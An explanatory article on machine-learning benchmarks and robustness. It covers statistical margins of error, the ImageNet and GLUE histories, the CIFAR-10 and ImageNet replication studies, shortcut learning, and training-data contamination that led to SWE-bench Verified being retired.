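# Robustness Evaluation and Headline Benchmark Performance in Machine Learning

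## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does robustness add?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare systems. It has a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single number, the headline score, such as the share of photographs a system labels correctly or the share of exam questions it gets right. Robustness is how well that performance holds up when the input or the conditions change in ways that should not change the right answer. Researchers measure it by blurring the photographs, rewording the questions or moving the system to a new setting, and then scoring the system again.

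A headline score measures performance on a particular dataset under a particular scoring rule. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the dataset and scoring rule from the task they stand in for, which can be stated in words, such as recognising what a photograph shows. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, is one of many stand-ins for image recognition. People care about these stand-ins because they read progress on them as progress on the task, and evidence is needed to show how far that inference holds.

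### The test set and its margin of error

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. If researchers graded it on those same examples, a system that had only memorised them would get full marks. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set, which the system learns from, and a test set, which they withhold until grading. Careful teams also set aside a validation set for choosing among versions of the system, so that they use the test set only once, at the end.

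In practice, according to slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021), researchers download a public dataset with a fixed split and check model after model against the same test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that such reuse appears to void the statistical guarantee the split was meant to provide. The damage seems smaller than the theory suggests. Liao and colleagues report little or no overfitting from this reuse on several popular benchmarks, most of them classification tests, after as much as a decade.

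A benchmark score matters only as a forecast of how the system will do on items that nobody has graded yet, since the answers to the test items are already known. This forecast assumes that the test items come from the same source as the later ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write that this assumption underlies "essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning". If it holds, a test works like an opinion poll, in which the pollster asks a random sample and infers the view of the whole population within a margin of error.

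*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. With 10,000 questions, this margin of error is at most about one percentage point, and at 90% accuracy it is about 0.6 points.

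Many tests are far smaller. HumanEval, a widely used programming test, has 164 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of nearly eight points. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two such models, compared only by their total scores, must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

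The simple formula also assumes that questions are drawn independently. Reading tests violate this assumption because they ask many questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in only 588 independent groups, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives.

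These calculations account only for sampling error. A poll of Danish voters with a two-point margin of error does not show how Norwegians will vote, however many Danes it includes. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Even generalized accuracy does not measure performance on questions unlike those in the test.

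The assumption is also harder to rely on for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they train on text from across the internet. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that outsiders cannot know or control what a model has already seen by the time it is tested. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which developers submit models and never get access to the data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

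### Two systems with the same success rate

Many newer benchmarks give a system tasks, such as repairing a program or changing an airline booking. Each attempt passes or fails, and the success rate is the share of tasks the system completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) states that average success rates dominate the evaluation of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Benchmarks typically report the success rate from a single run.

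Two systems can have the same benchmark score even if one fails on a particular kind of input and the other fails at random. Suppose an online shop tests two systems on 1,000 refund requests, 100 of which involve a payment in a foreign currency. System A gets every foreign-currency request wrong and all the others right. System B has a one-in-ten chance of getting any request wrong, whatever the currency. Both have a success rate of 90%.

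| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in one run over 1,000 requests | 900 | about 900 |
| Correct in every one of five runs | 900 | about 590 |
| Success rate once staff take all foreign-currency requests | 100% | 90% |
| Success rate if foreign-currency requests grow to 40% of the total | 60% | 90% |

The shop can start using System A right away if it sends every foreign-currency request to a person. No such rule exists for System B, because the requests it will get wrong look just like the rest. The shop would have to check all 1,000 refunds or accept about 100 bad ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws the same contrast, saying that targeted mitigation is possible when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks but not when they occur on different tasks in each run.

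The shop could run System B three times on each request and take the majority answer, which would raise its success rate to about 97% if the errors are independent. This works only if the agent does nothing irreversible, such as sending money, before the vote. System A is easy to manage only if the shop knows where it fails. The 90% score doesn't show this, and a shop that never sorted its failures by currency would be no better off with System A than with System B.

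The last row of the table matters most for robustness. System A's 90% success rate depended as much on the shop's customers as on the system. When more of them pay from abroad, the rate falls to 60%, though the software is the same. System B is erratic, but its success rate does not depend on where the customers live.

Real systems mix the two patterns, and the mixture varies by subject. NIST looked at two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set contains word problems about small tables of data, and the other contains logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions, which is closer to System A. Results on the logic questions were closer to System B.

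### Four kinds of change

Robustness tests differ in what they change and in who chooses the change. The University of Washington course sorts them by whether the change was generated by a computer or occurred in the world, and by whether it depends on the particular model under test. For a general reader, it helps to add rewording as a separate kind, which makes four kinds in total.

Natural shift means the new items are real and unaltered but come from somewhere else. For example, a hospital buys a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays, and the program does worse there than at the hospital that developed it because the scanners and patients are different. Liao and colleagues cite such cases.

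In synthetic corruption, a computer damages an ordinary test item in a controlled way, for example by blurring a photograph to imitate a smeared lens or adding typing errors to a question. The tester has both the original and the damaged version, and can adjust how severe the damage is. The damage is artificial, however, and real smears vary more than the blur a filter produces.

Meaning-preserving variation changes the form of an input but not its quality. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". A system that handles only one of these is of little use to the public. An agent's environment can also vary without changing the meaning, as when a database returns its columns in a different order or writes the date differently.

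In a deliberate attack, an opponent searches for a change that makes the system fail. For example, a sender of junk mail might misspell a word until the filter lets the message through. With images, the changes can be too faint for a person to notice. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, shows pictures of a phone that still look like a phone to people but that the classifier labels as a radio. Because the opponent chooses the change for that particular system, the result gives information about worst-case performance, while the other tests usually describe average performance.

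The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A typing error counts as corruption if it occurs at random, but as an attack if someone chose it. Spratling doubts that anyone can say where "the same source" ends, since every image outside the training set differs from it in some way. The amount of change also does not predict the difficulty. Two photographs of one object from different angles may have almost no pixels in common and still be easy to match, while an attacked image is almost identical to the original and fools the classifier.

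Every legitimate robustness test must change the input without changing the correct answer, and whether the correct answer stays the same depends on the task. Spratling gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen. A program that names objects should still call it a phone, but a program that looks for defects should change its answer because of the crack.

Stability has no value by itself. A program that answers "phone" to every picture is unaffected by blur, rewording or attack, but it is useless. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) treats accuracy as the more basic requirement and robustness as a further one that a system should meet before deployment.

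### Consistency, robustness and reliability

A consistency test runs the same task again with nothing changed. Older kinds of system hardly needed one, since an image classifier, for example, can normally give its single best answer directly. Wang explains that language models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. This is partly because they are designed to choose words with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of the variation. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever a model allowed it and ran every task five times, but still found agents that solved a task on one run and failed it on another. They list rounding effects and the load on shared servers among the possible causes.

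A robustness test has to separate this variation from the effect of the change being tested. Suppose the shop gives System B the 1,000 refund requests twice, reworded the second time, and the rewording has no effect on its performance. About 90 of the requests it first got right will now fail, and about 90 of those it first got wrong will succeed. A tester who counted only the new failures would wrongly conclude that System B is sensitive to wording. To avoid this error, the tester can also repeat the original test unchanged and count how many results differ.

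Reliability is the wider property of behaving dependably. Rabanser and colleagues base their account of it on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability (how well the system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds) and safety (how much harm its failures do). A system can therefore be robust but unreliable, for example if it handles any phrasing but states the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

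Researchers do not agree on what "robustness" covers. The international standard that Princeton University cites ties reliability to performance under given conditions and robustness to performance under varied ones, so the two are related but neither is part of the other. Kumar and Mishra extend robustness to include fairness and factual accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study, while many researchers who work on images focus on them. Two published "robustness" figures may therefore be based on entirely different types of change.

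### Internal and external validity

There are two kinds of doubt about a benchmark score, and robustness bears mainly on one of them. The first kind concerns internal validity, which is whether the measurement was sound on its own terms. Liao and colleagues, who drew on 107 critical surveys of evaluation practice, list problems such as wrong labels, test sets too small to distinguish the models being compared, comparisons with unfairly weak models, and test items that also appear in the training data. In CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny labelled pictures, one in ten test images had a duplicate in the training set, and models did up to 14% worse, in relative terms, after researchers removed the duplicates.

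External validity concerns whether a result carries over to other data and to the task people care about. The X-ray program may fail at the next hospital even if its score is internally valid. A robustness test checks by experiment some of what would otherwise be assumed, but it also needs both kinds of validity. A rewording that accidentally changes the meaning undermines the test's internal validity. A set of computer-generated blurs can give a repeatable score that predicts little about performance with a camera behind a wet windscreen. Whether such a score measures robustness at all is a question of construct validity, the fit between a test and the property it is meant to measure.

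How much of a benchmark result has to carry over to new data depends on what the score is for. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that model rankings hold up surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. It adds that rankings have become less trustworthy for language models, some of which have trained on far more test-like material than others. A ranking that holds may be enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, but the shop needs an accuracy figure that holds, because it has to know whether ten or forty refunds in a hundred will go wrong.

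## How did ImageNet and GLUE drive progress?

ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, are standard examples of benchmarks that sped up a whole field. Both use an older method, which requires a precisely stated problem, shared data, a scoring rule and a public ranking, as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). US government funders made this method standard in the 1980s, after years of supporting researchers who did not deliver what they had promised.

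### Shared tests before ImageNet

Around 1960, several American laboratories had programs for reading handwritten characters, and each tested its program on its own samples. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, recount how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested a rival method on them. The method's inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, but it got 19.6% on the new cards. Highleyman then offered to mail the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. One of the rival method's inventors trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

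The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made this habit a condition of funding. It had spent millions on AI in the 1960s with few conditions and few results, and by the mid-1980s sponsors were wary. In 1986 a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, started a speech recognition programme in which NIST created the shared data and he judged success by scores on it. One product was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, released on CD-ROM in 1988. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes the language researcher Kenneth Church, who called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". One participant who disliked it compared it to being back in first grade.

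Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different order of events. It reports that a DARPA speech benchmark in 1987 showed that leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and that this helped bring on the funding drought. In *Datasets*, the drought came first and the benchmark was how the field got out of it. Both could be partly right, since one approach's poor results on the benchmark gave funders a reason to back another.

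### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet's creators collected photographs from search engines and the photo site Flickr for thousands of nouns, and about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked whether each picture matched its noun. The yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used an odd selection of 1,000 of these categories, including 118 breeds of dog. It had about 1.2 million training images and 100,000 test images. In 2010, the previous leading contest had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images.

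For each test image, a program submitted five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matches the official label. Allowing five guesses avoids penalising a program for naming a second object that is also in the picture. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the organisers at first also measured error on single guesses, and tried a measure that penalised mistaking one dog breed for another less than mistaking a dog for a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, the simplest.

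| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

The organisers changed some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first three figures are only roughly comparable, but the 2012 jump is far too big for that to matter. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods had stopped improving. Those methods fed hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures into a separate classifier. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which learns its own visual features from the pixels by applying the same small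 filters across the whole image.

By 2017 little error remained, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the contest's job as "essentially done". It also credits ResNet as the first system to beat the human error rate, but *Deep Image* (2015) cites earlier results from Microsoft (4.94%) and Google (4.82%) that were already below the usual human figure of 5.1%.

Russakovsky and colleagues got that human figure from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more with an error of 5.1%. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong. More than a third of the first annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions such as dog breeds, and about a quarter came from not knowing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had trouble with tiny objects, drawings and photographs with colour filters, which hardly ever fooled the human. Because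 the contest was scored on average error, teams had little reason to fix these weaknesses in particular.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark of nine tasks, in April 2018. One task is to classify a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, and another is to classify a film review as positive or negative. Three involve determining whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, or how similar they are. The other four test inference, for example whether one sentence follows from another or whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

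The GLUE score is the average of the nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, their average is the task score. Most of the metrics are percentages of correct answers, but grammaticality and similarity use correlations, so a GLUE score of 80 does not mean a system got 80% of the questions right. The training sets range from a few hundred examples to several hundred thousand. A system that learned each task from scratch would do badly on the small ones, so GLUE favoured systems that also learned from other data.

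In October 2018 Google's BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, more than seven points above the previous best. Its developers first trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text, then trained it a little more on each task. The human baseline, an estimate from crowd workers who had seen brief instructions and a few examples, was 87.1. Systems passed it in June 2019, fourteen months after GLUE's release.

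SuperGLUE, its replacement, was already out by then. It kept two of GLUE's hardest tasks and added six, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing the likelier cause of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The score was again an average over tasks. The human baseline was 89.8, and its designers' best BERT system scored 71.5. Google's T5 reached 88.9 within about five months, and by early January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa had passed the human baseline with 90.3.

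### Why a shared test might speed up research

Automatic scoring lets a researcher change a program, run it on the shared data and see the same day whether the score went up, without convening a panel of judges. The speech researchers in Wayne's programme had objected to being tested twice a year, but according to Church they were soon testing themselves every hour. Church called this hill climbing, which means taking many small steps and keeping the ones that raise the score. Hill climbing is useful only if a higher score also means a better system.

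A shared test also makes it easier to build on others' work, because researchers can check a borrowed method against its published score before trying to improve it. In 2013, a year after AlexNet, the vast majority of ImageNet entries were convolutional networks. Researchers built up software for running the benchmark, and they often tried a design on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny images, before a full ImageNet run. Borrowing went further with GLUE. Google published BERT's code and its trained network, so a laboratory that could not have afforded to train BERT could adapt it to a new task in hours.

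Competition brought in people and money. The ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Competition can also direct effort towards things that nobody needs. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. The winning entry, in 2009, combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films and could see what people watched, which made predicted ratings less important.

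The Netflix case shows why the other mechanisms depend on a benchmark selecting methods that transfer, meaning methods that also help on other problems. The methods that won ImageNet did transfer. Developers routinely train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a different set of categories, and *Datasets* notes that when real applications use the contest data, they often use it this way. GLUE's score partly reflected transfer because it averaged results over nine tasks, so a trick that helped on only one barely changed it.

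### Rankings that replicate and scores that do not

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, finds this success puzzling. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the usual case against benchmarks, including Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistic loses its value as a measure once people compete on it. Yet thousands of researchers competed on ImageNet for years, with the data freely available, and it still identified better models. In an essay for the institute, Hardt attributes this to the models' ranking, which carries over to other datasets even though their accuracy figures do not.

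Recht and colleagues had already found some evidence for this, since models ranked in nearly the same order on a newly collected ImageNet test set. But the new images came from the same website and covered the same categories, and the models had all trained on ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) removed these similarities by building a dataset with as many categories as ImageNet and 1,000 images in each, but with no categories in common. They took the images from a huge web crawl and chose them by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong.

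They then took nine network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They knew which ranking to expect and could have kept tuning a disappointing model until it ranked where they expected, so they fixed in advance how much tuning each design would get.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, ranging from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the correlation between relative gains on the two datasets was 0.99. The gains also matched closely when the test images were blurred, cropped or otherwise altered at random.

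Clean labels may therefore matter less for ranking models than people assumed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a similar theoretical result: if annotators are unreliable, it is better to label many items once than a few items several times.

The ImageNot experiment has a selection problem, however. All nine designs are famous because they did well on ImageNet. The experiment shows that such designs also do well on another dataset, but it could not include a design that failed on ImageNet and would have done well on ImageNot. The two datasets are also the same size, and both consist of photographs from the web. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge earlier work in which the ranking of designs held less well on smaller, older datasets, although accuracy on those datasets still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

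### How much was due to the benchmark?

The contest's records help separate some of the causes of progress in the 2010s, although nobody can test what would have happened without it. In 2012 the official entries all trained on the same labelled images, so data alone cannot explain why AlexNet finished almost ten percentage points ahead. Another submitted version of AlexNet, trained on extra ImageNet pictures, lowered the error only from 16.4% to 15.3%. Hardware alone cannot explain the lead either. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, but a University of Amsterdam team had already used one in 2011 to train an older type of classifier.

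Russakovsky and colleagues similarly tried to separate the effect of more data from that of better methods in object detection, in which a program must draw a box around every object in a picture. Between 2013 and 2014, the training set grew and the best score rose from 22.6% to 43.9%. The Amsterdam team's 2013 method improved from 22.6% to 26.3% when retrained on the 2014 data, a gain of about four points from the added data. Its new method scored 32.0% on the same data, nearly six points higher.

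Such comparisons understate the role of data, because they start when everyone already had a lot of it. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters and might well have lost if it had been trained on only 20,000 pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the amount of training data, together with efficient software and graphics processors, made it possible to learn directly from images. Data and hardware on this scale seem to have been necessary for the 2012 result, even if they do not explain who won.

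The central idea, convolutional networks, predates the ImageNet contest. A table of results from 1999 in *Datasets* lists them with error rates below 1% on handwritten digits. The contest added a public comparison that sceptics could not easily dismiss, and most of the field switched methods within a year. The strongest evidence for the contest's influence is how fast a good method spread. Nobody knows how many years this saved. If ImageNot is a guide, another dataset of similar size and variety could have had the same effect.

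GLUE's contribution was narrower. ImageNet supplied training data as well as a test, whereas BERT's training text came mostly from books and Wikipedia. The transformer, the network design behind BERT, came from research on machine translation. Hardt attributes the later rise of language models largely to scale, since transformers were easy to enlarge and predicting the next word needs no human labels. GLUE showed clearly within months that one pretrained network could beat specialised systems across many tasks, but it did not provide the text or computing power needed to build one.

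### What has changed for language models

Hardt now considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 profile. Hardt's essay identifies three ways the ImageNet era was different.

In the ImageNet contest's main ranking, every team used the same training data. Language models are trained on different data, and Hardt compares a model that has seen more test-like material to a student who crammed for the exam. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but evaluators must be able to retrain the models, and the score measures the retrained model rather than the one a customer would buy.

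Language benchmarks also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates the same difficulties as combining votes in an election. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank on five tasks, and model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two. Then somebody enters a weak model, C.

| | Rank on tasks 1–3 | Rank on tasks 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C enters | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
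| B, before C enters | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C enters | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C enters | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. An average of scores, like GLUE's, avoids this problem because a model's score does not depend on which other models are included. However, a task on which models differ by 30 points influences the ranking far more than one on which they differ by two. Hardt argues that benchmarks face an unavoidable trade-off, in which more varied tasks make the ranking more sensitive to changes that should not matter. The stability found with ImageNot therefore may not extend to multi-task benchmarks.

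The third difference is who marks the answers. ImageNet's labels came from people who could recognise what was in the images, such as a dog. When models write essays or solve problems that few people can check, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct this bias with a small number of human judgements. But Hardt reports that when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best such correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. A team with 1,000 expert judgements gets at most the precision of 2,000, no matter how many answers the judge model marks.

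Some researchers have tried to keep benchmarks useful by repeatedly adding questions that the current best models get wrong. Hardt's group proved mathematically that progress under this procedure can stall after a few rounds.

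## Why can a high success rate overstate what a system can do?

ImageNet accuracy ranked models correctly but did not predict how accurate they would be on other data. A score overstates how well a system will do elsewhere whenever something besides the intended ability helps it pass. The test items may be easier than those the system will meet later, or it may rely on a rule that works only for those items. It may also have trained on the answers, or found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Researchers have measured all of these effects, and some of their studies also found errors that make scores too low.

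### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, matching the originals as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection the original was drawn from, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, and online workers checked them using the original task format. They then tested existing models from about a decade of research on both the old and new images.

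Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Test and model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, an older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
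| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

These figures are based on one guess per image. With five guesses, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the contest winners five years earlier.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let A stand for accuracy, S for the original test set and D for the source it came from, with S′ and D′ for the new ones. Then:

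A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the adaptivity gap (how much years of tuning on the same test images have inflated the score), the distribution gap (how much harder the new source is) and the sampling error (luck in drawing the new images). The equation is true by definition, so explaining the drop requires estimating these terms. Sampling error is at most about one point for 10,000 images, far too small to account for the 11-point drop.

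For a single model, nobody can separate the effect of tuning on the test images from the effect of a difference between the old and new images, because nobody can measure accuracy on the whole source the images came from. Recht and colleagues compared many models instead. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had caused the drop, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. The gains grew. Each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is strong evidence against overfitting that gets worse with time. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still account for the same number of points in every model's drop.

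Recht and colleagues read these slopes as a sign that more accurate models are also more robust, but a simple mathematical model in their paper suggests a less flattering explanation. It assigns each system a skill and each image a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, every system moves down by the same distance on a bell curve, and a system near 100% loses far fewer points than a weaker one. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table fit this well, since both models move by about 0.45 standard deviations, though one loses 3 points and the other more than 12. Recht and colleagues offer the mathematical model only as an illustration of how such a pattern could arise.

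That leaves the distribution gap as their leading explanation, and a further experiment supports it. Online workers had checked the Flickr pictures by viewing a grid of candidates for one category and selecting those that belonged. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, a rough guide to how easily people recognise it. Recht and colleagues assembled three ImageNet test sets with different average selection frequencies and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand. Models scored about 12 points below their original accuracy on the set with an average of 73%, 3 points below on the set with 85%, and 2 points above on the set with 93%. Choosing different correctly labelled pictures from the same website therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, as much as the whole spread among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

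### How much of the ImageNet drop was an artefact?

The 73% set produced the headline result because the original ImageNet pictures averaged 71% in the same exercise. By this measure the two sets were equally easy, so a 12-point drop was puzzling. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the sets were not equally easy.

The trouble comes from noise in the selection frequencies, since only about ten workers judged each picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare the matching to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that landed heads every time. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but in the next ten flips they will land heads only about five times. Flickr search results contain many poor pictures, and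 a few of those got high selection frequencies by chance. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, so a high selection frequency for one of them was more likely to be accurate.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The originals now averaged 85.2% and the replacements 80.7%. They also repeated the matching on the first study's raw data, using five judgements per picture instead of ten. The extra noise widened the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

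They then estimated how the models would have done on new pictures that matched the originals. Using the 40 fresh judgements alone cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those judgements are somewhat noisy, and a standard statistical correction for that noise brought the drop to 4.6. A fuller model of the noise brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The remaining drop could still include both overfitting and a real difference between the sources.

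The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Recht and colleagues had already concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how the harder ones got in. The correction greatly weakens the claim that models lose 11 points on a faithful copy of the original test. But models still lose about that much when the images get a little harder, and nobody matches the images in a real application to ImageNet's. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were harder for the models as on the original ones, which suggests that some of this difficulty is specific to machines.

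### Right answers from the wrong rule

A system can also pass by using a shortcut, a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test that is a well-known demonstration of this problem in models trained on MNLI. MNLI is one of GLUE's tests of whether a second sentence follows from a first.

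In MNLI, when every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the second usually follows from the first. A model can therefore do well on such pairs by checking for shared words and ignoring the grammar. McCoy and colleagues generated pairs for which this rule is right half the time. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", even though all its words occur in that sentence.

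BERT got about 84% of MNLI right. On HANS it was nearly always right where the word-overlap rule works, but did far worse than guessing where the rule fails. A model that was confused by the sentences would have got about half of them right, so the lower score suggests that BERT was following the rule. When McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data, the models improved a great deal, so at least part of the weakness came from what was missing in MNLI.

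Image models seem to take shortcuts too. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to identify all the objects in 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They found objects from at least two ImageNet categories in 2,156 of the pictures, although each picture has only one official label. In 650 of those, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. Models still gave the official label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random.

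One such label is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. Pictures with this label often show a soldier whose uniform takes up more of the frame than the helmet, and "military uniform" is also an ImageNet category. Pictures labelled "military uniform" rarely include the helmet, so a model that detects both is more likely to be marked correct if it answers "pickelhaube". The model has probably learned something about how ImageNet's creators collected their pictures, which doesn't help it label pictures that other people collected.

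### Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination lets a system pass by recalling the answer. It was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to stop as well. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. In each task, a model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had screened a larger collection for unfair tasks, and developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

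OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that models had trained on the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. One required a parameter with a particular name that the bug report did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the set. All three could reproduce the official fix or the task's wording for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only its ID number.

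The other reason is that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests rejected working fixes that weren't written in one particular way. In other cases, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

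The 138 tasks were the hard ones, so that percentage does not describe the whole set. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If a system with no inside knowledge fails all 82, it cannot score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. This close to the limit, a model that has memorized the official repairs can outscore a model that is better at programming but has not memorized them.

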